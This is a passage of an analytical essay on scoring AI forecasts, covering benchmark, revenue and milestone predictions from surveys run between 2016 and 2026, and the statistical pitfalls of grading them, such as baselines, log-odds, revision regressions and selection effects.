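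It isn't clear that this question should count. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025. In May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, who helped run the survey, wrote in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) that the question would resolve as ambiguous because the new framework tracked these risks differently. The final results still count it as a "yes". Without it, the average Brier score is 0.141 and the skill is above 40%.

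### Splitting the revenue error

The survey also asked for the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion, or 1.9 times as much. This ratio is more informative than the $14.4 billion difference because the run rate grows by multiples. It can be split into the error in the starting figure and the error in the growth forecast from it. Respondents saw figures adding up to $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part dated from August 2024, and the true total was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024.

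outcome/forecast = (true baseline/stated baseline) × (actual growth/forecast growth)

1.90 = 1.36 × 1.40

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

0.642 = 0.309 + 0.333

The stale baseline therefore accounts for 48% of the error, and underestimated growth accounts for 52%. If the error were split in dollars, the shares would depend on which correction was made first. The baseline's share would be 40% if the baseline were corrected first and 56% if growth were corrected first.

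The calculation assumes that respondents took $4.7 billion as the December value and expected it to grow 3.4-fold in a year. But the question gave the August date. For a respondent who noticed it, the forecast covered 16 months, and 3.4-fold growth over 16 months is about 2.5-fold a year. That is within the range of 2-fold to 3-fold that Epoch found in many of the written explanations. This respondent's error came entirely from expecting too little growth, not from the old baseline. The question also quoted OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which may have given others a different starting point. The stale baseline therefore probably explains at most half of the error.

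The survey question contained enough data to build several naive forecasts. In the table, skill uses the absolute error in logarithms, and the two trend forecasts also extend Anthropic's growth since September 2023 and leave out xAI, which was still tiny:

| Naive baseline | Its forecast | Skill of the median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $4.7 billion | 66% |
| OpenAI's growth from June to August 2024 continues | $12.0 billion | 31% |
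| OpenAI's growth from December 2023 to August 2024 continues | $24.5 billion | −200% |

The median forecast is much more accurate than the first two baselines and much less accurate than the third. A grader who chose the baseline after seeing the outcome could therefore report almost any verdict.

### Percentage points or log-odds

Benchmark scores raise a similar problem because they have a ceiling. The survey's median forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software faults, and too low for OSWorld, a test of simple tasks on a computer:

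| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 | +0.55 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | −0.57 |

The OSWorld error is almost twice the SWE-bench error in percentage points, but the two are about equal in log-odds, because a percentage point is a larger change in log-odds near the top of the scale. On SWE-bench, forecasters expected models to fail 12% of the tasks, and the best model failed 19.1%, or 1.6 times as many. Percentage points are better for measuring how many tasks get done, while log-odds are better for judging a trend that the forecaster extended in log-odds.

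Log-odds errors also depend on the highest achievable score. If faulty questions made any score above 90% impossible on SWE-bench, a forecast of 88% would predict nearly perfect performance. Measured against that maximum, the forecast's error would grow from 0.55 to 1.60.

The recorded result can be uncertain too. Epoch first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The benchmark's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, after respondents had made their forecasts, so the result was partly for a different test.

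### Regressing errors on revisions

Nordhaus's test compares successive revisions and needs no outcome. When outcomes are available, a related test asks whether a group's revision predicts its remaining error. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, fit

outcome − average forecast = a + β × (average forecast − previous average forecast)

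Under full-information rational expectations, β is zero because forecasters already know their latest revision. If β is positive, outcomes tend to exceed the group's new forecast after the group raises it, so the group has revised too little. If β is negative, the group has revised too much.

The slope also gives an estimate of how slowly information spreads. Under sticky information, with a share s of forecasters updating in each period,

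β = (1 − s)/s

If 25% of forecasters update, the average forecast moves 25% of the way to the well-informed forecast and has three times as far left to go, so β is 3. In the 2010 version of Coibion and Gorodnichenko's paper, the estimate of β for professional forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010 was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. That implies that about 45% of forecasters updated each quarter, or that a typical forecaster updated every six to seven months.

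The slope for the average forecast can be positive even when no individual underreacts. Suppose everyone expects a rent of $2.50, and the true rent will be either $3.00 or $2.00, with equal probability. Each forecaster hears one quote, which is equally likely to be 50 cents too high or 50 cents too low. If the rent is going to be $3.00, about half of them hear $3.50, which is possible only if the rent will be $3.00, so they forecast $3.00. The other half hear $2.50, which fits both possibilities, so they stay at $2.50. The average forecast rises to $2.75 and is still 25 cents too low, so β is 1. Everyone used their own information perfectly, and nobody's revision predicts their own error, but the average is too low because no one heard everyone else's quotes.

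To find out how individuals behave, researchers have to run the regression on individual forecasts. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) did so for 22 series of US economic and financial forecasts. The slope was positive for the average forecast in 17 series but negative for individual forecasts in 14. They argue that forecasters overreact to their own news but don't react to news that only others have. In their model, the typical forecaster reacts about 50% more strongly than is rational.

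The individual result is less secure than the group one. If someone mistakenly records a forecast slightly too high, the revision goes up and the error goes down, which produces a negative slope without any overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues still found overreaction after checking for this. But Fuhrer found that respondents significantly underreact, using individual answers from three surveys, including one that Bordalo and colleagues used. Even the positive group slope may have another cause. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that it would also appear if forecasters were reluctant to look inconsistent, as Nordhaus and Durlauf suggested.

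### Too little data on AI

No series of AI capability or compute-price forecasts is long enough for this regression. The inflation estimate used about 40 years of quarterly forecasts and still had a standard error of 0.50. Two years of equally noisy quarterly data would give a standard error of about 2.3, which is too large to distinguish a slope of 1.23 from zero.

The available AI series are even shorter. The AI Digest survey has had two annual rounds, and only the first has full results. LEAP has run more surveys, but Murphy and colleagues gave each of the first three a different theme, so few questions repeat. The Richter-scale question provides one revision and will have no outcome until 2040. Metaculus has years of revisions to its forecasts of general AI, but each question concerns a single event. Kalshi's compute contracts produce an outcome every month, but its forward curves date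 only from July 2026.

The survey's FrontierMath question is the closest thing to a data point on whether forecasters overreact to news. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterward. Most of the later answers presumably came from different people, so the higher median may not reflect a revision. If it does, it looks like overreaction, because the forecast rose and then exceeded the result.

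Analysts have long forecast earnings for listed chip and cloud companies. Studies cited by Bordalo and colleagues found that analysts in general underreact when forecasting earnings a year ahead and overreact when forecasting long-term growth. Most of that record predates the AI boom, however, and provides little evidence about whether people who forecast AI itself make the same errors.

### Fewer tests than there seem to be

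Overlapping questions make a forecaster's track record look longer than it is, just as correlated errors make a panel of forecasters look larger than it is. Five AI benchmarks whose forecast errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 provide only about as much evidence as 1.5 independent questions. Forecasts also overlap in time. Someone who predicts the rental price of compute a year ahead, every month for two years, makes 24 forecasts, but consecutive forecasts cover 11 of the same months, so they are affected by many of the same surprises.

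Many people's answers to one question don't amount to many separate tests, because one surprising year can make everybody's range miss at once. Of the 111 respondents who gave a valid 80% range for AI companies' revenue, 57.7% had the outcome inside it, a poor result for ranges meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time.

Forecasters can only be compared fairly if they answered the same questions. In the language-model experiment by Jenkins and Cardei, differences between questions accounted for 85% of the variance in Brier scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.5%. Every question in the AI Digest survey was optional, and 380 people forecast one of the benchmarks but only 317 forecast revenue. Revenue was one of the year's biggest misses, so people who skipped that question avoided a large error.

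The record is smaller still because conditional forecasts can be scored only if their condition is met. The economists who predicted 3.3% growth under rapid AI progress gave that scenario a 14% chance. If it doesn't happen, neither their forecast nor a rival's forecast of 30% can be scored. A question can also depend on an unstated condition. The survey's fourth risk question, on persuasion, depended on OpenAI continuing to rate that risk, but OpenAI dropped the category. The median forecast had been 40%. Counting the question as a "no" would have lowered the average Brier score for all four questions to 0.233, which is better than the coin's 0.25, while counting it as a "yes" would have raised the average to 0.283, which is worse.

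### Wrong level or wrong date

A forecast's error can be measured in time as well as in level. The median forecast of AI companies' revenue, $16 billion, was too low by almost half. If revenue grew at a steady rate during 2025, it passed that level around the start of August, so the forecast was about five months late. When a quantity grows this fast, a small error in timing produces a large error in level.

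When a quantity grows slowly, a small error in its forecast value can correspond to an error of several years in timing. Survey participants forecast the share of Americans who would name advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was 0.625%, up from 0.45% in 2024. The forecast was only 1.4 percentage points too high, but the share would take another three and a half years to reach 2% if it kept growing at the same percentage rate.

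Forecasters should say in advance whether errors in value or errors in timing matter more to them. A company that has contracted to rent a fixed number of chips cares about the rent on the renewal date. Someone preparing for a dangerous capability has more reason to care about when it will arrive, because a forecast that is a year too late leaves them a year less to prepare.

### Choosing a winner afterwards

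With enough forecasters, somebody will have an excellent record by luck. If 421 people answered eight yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there would be an 81% chance that at least one got all eight right. A forecaster can also rank high despite a large error. For example, Cotra came third in the survey even though her revenue forecast was little better than the median.

Selecting forecasts has the same effect as selecting forecasters. The State of AI Report has made yearly predictions since 2018 and grades them itself. It also has a page of successes called "The Calls We Got Right". Readers can't calculate a success rate from that page without the full lists of predictions.

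Contests can also distort forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters have reason to report their true beliefs if they want the best expected score, but not if only first place counts. Bordalo and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters in winner-take-all contests rely too heavily on private information. Forecasters have a reason to differ from the crowd in these contests because someone who agrees with everybody else rarely wins outright.

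The best way to tell whether forecasters are skilled or lucky is to check whether this year's top forecasters also do well next year. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite evidence that the best economic forecasters in one period were no more likely than others to lead in the next. But Murphy and colleagues cite a study in which superforecasters kept their advantage over several years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Those tournaments had far more questions than any AI survey so far, which makes it easier to separate skill from luck. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, so its results can provide a small first test of whether the 2025 leaders were skilled.

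## How AI forecasts have turned out

Few AI forecasts have reached their target dates, but the oldest are now ten years old. Forecasts from before 2024 concerned systems that are long obsolete, but the forecasts are still useful as evidence of how people forecast AI.

### The milestones of 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked leading AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and 352 researchers answered. The paper on the survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), acknowledged that experts on politics had once made less accurate predictions than crude extrapolation. It argued that AI might be easier to predict, because long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware has been very regular. It added that the nearer milestones would eventually show which experts were reliable.

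In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander graded the median forecasts. He counted six milestones that arrived earlier than forecast and six that were late or overdue. The worst miss was on the video game Angry Birds, where researchers had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players by then, but it hadn't.

The even split between early and late errors depends on the grading date, so it may not mean the forecasts were unbiased. In 2023, a forecast of 2026 could be counted as wrong only if the milestone had already arrived, which made the forecast too late. Of the fifteen milestones with a median forecast of 2026, six had arrived and counted as errors, and the other nine weren't counted. Alexander's tables are also inconsistent about two milestones, transcribing speech and turning a video into a 3D scene. One table gives a date for each, and another lists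 both as unmet.

The result also depends on how the question was worded, because Alexander graded only the answers given as dates. When Grace asked researchers for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images, they said 2020, but when she asked for the chance by 2026, they also said 50%.

In summer 2022 Grace put the same questions to a new sample, and about 740 researchers answered. These are some of the medians:

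| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to open questions | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

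Alexander counted nine milestones that had arrived earlier than the 2022 survey's medians and none that had arrived later, though none could have been late yet because the earliest median was 2024. The nine early arrivals still count against the forecasts. AI had reached three of those milestones before the survey began, so the researchers were out of date as well as pessimistic. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, though the medians had put them four to ten years away. The researchers also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected order and the actual one.

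Alexander suspects that many researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, rather than a date. Someone who always says "about six years" is right in 2016 about something that arrives in 2022, but badly wrong if they say it again in 2022. The typical date moved three years later between the surveys. It should have moved six years if researchers had thought purely in years from now, and not at all if they had thought in dates and learned nothing new.

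### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from the forecasting platform Hypermind, which pays people for accuracy. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the forecasts for June 2022, nine or ten months ahead, with the results:

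| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain some of the MMLU miss but doesn't explain the MATH miss. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the actual MATH score of 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH for 2026 with no such limit. They gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% in 2026, and AI reached that level four years before then.

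But the MATH forecast of 12.7% was too low only because a model called Minerva set a record of 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. The best score before that was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the contest had ended a day earlier.

By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares these with several forecasts from summer 2022, including his own. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his MATH forecast and the 66th percentile of his MMLU forecast, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5% when Steinhardt pointed out that just combining two published methods would give about 74%.

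Steinhardt also checked whether his MATH forecast had been right for the reasons he gave. He had listed most of the causes of the gain, but forgot that newer models would train on more data and could be worse than older ones in some respects. He thinks the largest contribution, about eight points, came from fine-tuning a model on correct step-by-step solutions. He had expected better step-by-step reasoning to help, but mostly through changes in how people used a model after it was trained.

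### The 2022 tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions about three benchmark scores in 2024. It closed in October 2022, so the lead time was roughly two years. Participants also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group assigned to what happened:

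| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

These figures are presumably the chances each group gave of AI doing at least this well. If so, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions, and both groups expected too little progress. But there were only four questions, and the same advances in language models drove the results on all of them. If the four effectively count as one question, even a well-calibrated group would give a figure of 9.7% or lower about one time in ten.

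The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their advantage on AI may therefore come from general optimism about technology as much as from knowledge of AI.

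By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Across those 38, predicting no change and extending the current trend both beat the individual forecasters. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both methods do well on such questions. But predicting no change would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks.

### The survey of 2025

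The questions in the AI Digest survey came due on 31 December 2025, about a year after people answered them. The 421 respondents were an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reports how they did on the five benchmarks and on public concern about technology:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held the result |
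|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

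On every benchmark, the median forecast was closer to the result than the starting value was. Two medians were almost exactly right, partly by luck. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of its seven tasks, and Epoch thinks untested newer models might have scored higher. The FrontierMath median combines forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3, and the two groups erred in opposite directions.

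On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% ranges contained the result, so these respondents were not overconfident as a group. (The share for OSWorld may have been calculated before Epoch corrected that result.) However, only about a third of those who answered gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

Respondents expected public concern about AI to rise more than fourfold, but it rose by about 40%. The size of this error depends on the months chosen. Cotra gives 1% for December 2025 alone in her Planned Obsolescence post, which would make the median forecast twice the actual figure instead of three times. The few respondents who forecast more than 5% thought that job losses and worries about safety would push AI up the list of national problems.

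Unusually, Cotra's own forecasts were too high for nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low for revenue.

### Results so far for 2026

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the LEAP panel forecast the best score AI would reach in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert said 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, reaching the experts' median for 2030 about five years early. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the question would resolve at that level or higher.

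The set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment, so the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. On such a small set, a model that would solve a third of similar problems in the long run could easily solve only three or as many as seven. The question also asked about the record score, which is more likely to come from a lucky attempt. The forecast was clearly too low for the question the panel answered, but the result is weaker evidence about how fast models were improving.

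Cotra's forecasts for 2026 include ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier ones by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, so she expected roughly five successes. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives the position on 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Beat Pokémon: done | Match a top player of Slay the Spire 2: not done |
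| Logistics | Plan a child's party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a festival-quality short film: not done |
| Game design | Make a basic visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: disputed |

In the dispute over the journal paper, several people doubted that an AI agent could explain its results well enough to publish them, although agents had solved more than a dozen open research questions. Cotra judged that AI was becoming able to do such tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She warned that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

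In November 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini launched a large survey, *You should forecast the future of AI*, which asked readers 30 questions about 2027 and 2030 and had them give a 90% range for each quantity. The outcomes are not yet known, but he could already check the answers for overconfidence by comparing the ranges with each other. If a third of respondents say 10–20, a third say 30–40 and a third say 50–60, at most a third can be right. Carlini's *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) found that the actual ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most about half of the respondents could be right, when 90% should be. The AI Digest respondents did much better on benchmarks, perhaps because they forecast only one year ahead.

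### Which way the errors ran

People often say that forecasters underestimate AI. The scored forecasts support this for some subjects and contradict it for others:

| Subject | More or sooner than forecast | Less or later than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and exams | MATH and MMLU in 2022; Olympiad gold | – |
| Computer work | LiveCodeBench Pro, Cybench, OSWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
| Games | Explaining its own moves | StarCraft, Angry Birds |
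| Physical work | – | Folding laundry; helping novices in a biology laboratory |
| Resisting trick images | – | Altered images in 2022 |
| Money and attention | AI companies' revenue; H100 rents | Public concern |

Forecasters most clearly underestimated AI progress on tasks with written answers that are easy to check. They overestimated it where AI has to handle physical objects, or where people have to change what they do or think. There were exceptions to both patterns. Revenue grew far faster than forecast, even though it depends on what people do, and forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, even though its answers are easy to check. Several cells are also based on only one question each.

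Scenario writers have overestimated the pace of AI progress, unlike most survey respondents, who underestimated it. The AI Futures Project found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. So whether forecasters were too cautious depends on whose forecasts are scored. The AI Digest medians may have been close because its respondents expected very fast progress, and a panel with more typical views could have greatly underestimated results on the same benchmarks.

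### Testing the explanations

Anchoring, or staying too close to a number one has just seen, probably explains about half of the Cybench miss. The survey told respondents that the best score was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later discovered that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents added 27 points to the figure they saw, the right figure would have led them to 72%, ten points below the result instead of twenty. A participant in Steinhardt's contest suspected something similar there, because Hypermind plotted the current score beside each question. But anchoring can't explain the miss on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents worked from the old score of 55%, which should have pulled the median forecast down, yet the median was still too high.

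Another explanation is that people fail to extend a visible trend. The tournament supports this, since a simple trend rule beat most individuals. The written explanations for Cybench do too, since several respondents wrote only that the tasks were hard, without looking at how fast scores had been rising. But the explanation doesn't fit MATH in 2021, when there was hardly any trend to extend because researchers had tried only a few models and the best score was 6.9%. It also doesn't fit SWE-bench Verified, where people expected the usual steep climb to continue to about 90%, but scores levelled off sooner.

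Some Cybench respondents doubted that laboratories would publish high scores on a hacking test. They were wrong in this case, as Anthropic published the winning result when its Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had set up. But such doubts can't explain much of the overall pattern. Epoch points out that the same reasoning applies to all of OpenAI's risk ratings, and the median respondent still expected two of them to rise.

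Sudden jumps from new methods are the explanation that best fits the largest misses. Minerva raised the top score on MATH from 7% to 50%, and o3 raised the top score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24% less than two months after the benchmark came out. A commenter on Steinhardt's first results added an older example, the language test LAMBADA, where the top score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

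Jumps also make good median forecasts look pessimistic. Suppose a benchmark score has a 25% chance each year of rising 40 points after a breakthrough, and otherwise rises five. The correct median forecast is a gain of five points every year. Over four typical years, that forecast is right three times and 35 points too low once, so it is almost nine points too low on average and never too high. A better test is whether the forecaster gave the jump the right probability, which here is 25%. Most forecasters of MATH failed that test because they gave the actual result a very low probability. They couldn't have known that Minerva was coming, but the history of other new benchmarks should have led them to use wider ranges.

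The choice of questions could produce the same pattern even with good forecasters. People like to write questions about benchmarks that are new, difficult and in the news. When the best score is 7%, the record can rise by 93 points but can't fall, so any large surprise has to be upward. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was too high only on the benchmark with the highest starting score. Of Steinhardt's four subjects, progress fell short of the forecast only on resistance to altered images, a less fashionable subject. Measuring this effect would require drawing questions at random from a long list of benchmarks, including ones that researchers later abandoned, which none of these exercises did.

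Differences in measurement can also produce forecast errors that look like psychological bias. People who forecast FrontierMath scores after o3's announcement overshot by about ten percentage points. They started from OpenAI's own measurement of 24% for o3, but the final result came from Epoch, whose tests gave o3 at most 18.7%. That difference could account for about half of the overshoot.

### Comparing groups of forecasters

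On the tournament's AI questions, the experts did better than the superforecasters. Steinhardt had reached the same conclusion in 2023, before those questions came due. He used Metaculus's latest forecasts for 2024 as a stand-in for the outcome:

| Chance of a score above the group's 95th percentile | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| If the group were well calibrated | 5% | 5% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
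| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |

Both groups seem to have been overconfident, the superforecasters more so. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 score on the MATH benchmark was only 55%, because most of them had not seen the Minerva result or had run out of time to use it.

Across all 38 resolved questions, the difference disappears. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant. On most LEAP questions, experts and superforecasters give similar answers, and where they differ, the experts usually expect more progress. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

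Expert forecasts also vary in how much effort goes into them. The AI researchers who answered Grace's 2022 survey did much worse than those who entered the tournament at about the same time. Steinhardt had noticed that his colleagues' casual guesses were worse than their formal predictions. He attributes this partly to effort and small cash prizes, and partly to selection, since people who enter a contest may know more about the subject. One participant in both the tournament and Steinhardt's contest had learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did, and so stayed out of that question.

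The clearest difference between groups is between the participants and the general public. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. That gain is several times larger than any difference between experts and superforecasters, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

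Crowds on Metaculus have a reasonable record on AI, though the evidence is limited. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a tournament that Metaculus and the AI Index ran from December 2018 to December 2019, with 2,700 predictions on AI questions. The average Brier score on the questions resolved by then was 0.146, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. But if only 18% of the events happened, always predicting 18% would have scored about the same. Alexander cites a later analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The crowd beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The margin may be smaller on AI questions because AI is harder to predict or because Metaculus chose harder questions about it.

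People who expect human-level AI soon have not been clearly better or worse at forecasting the next year. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a gap between the averages at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time.
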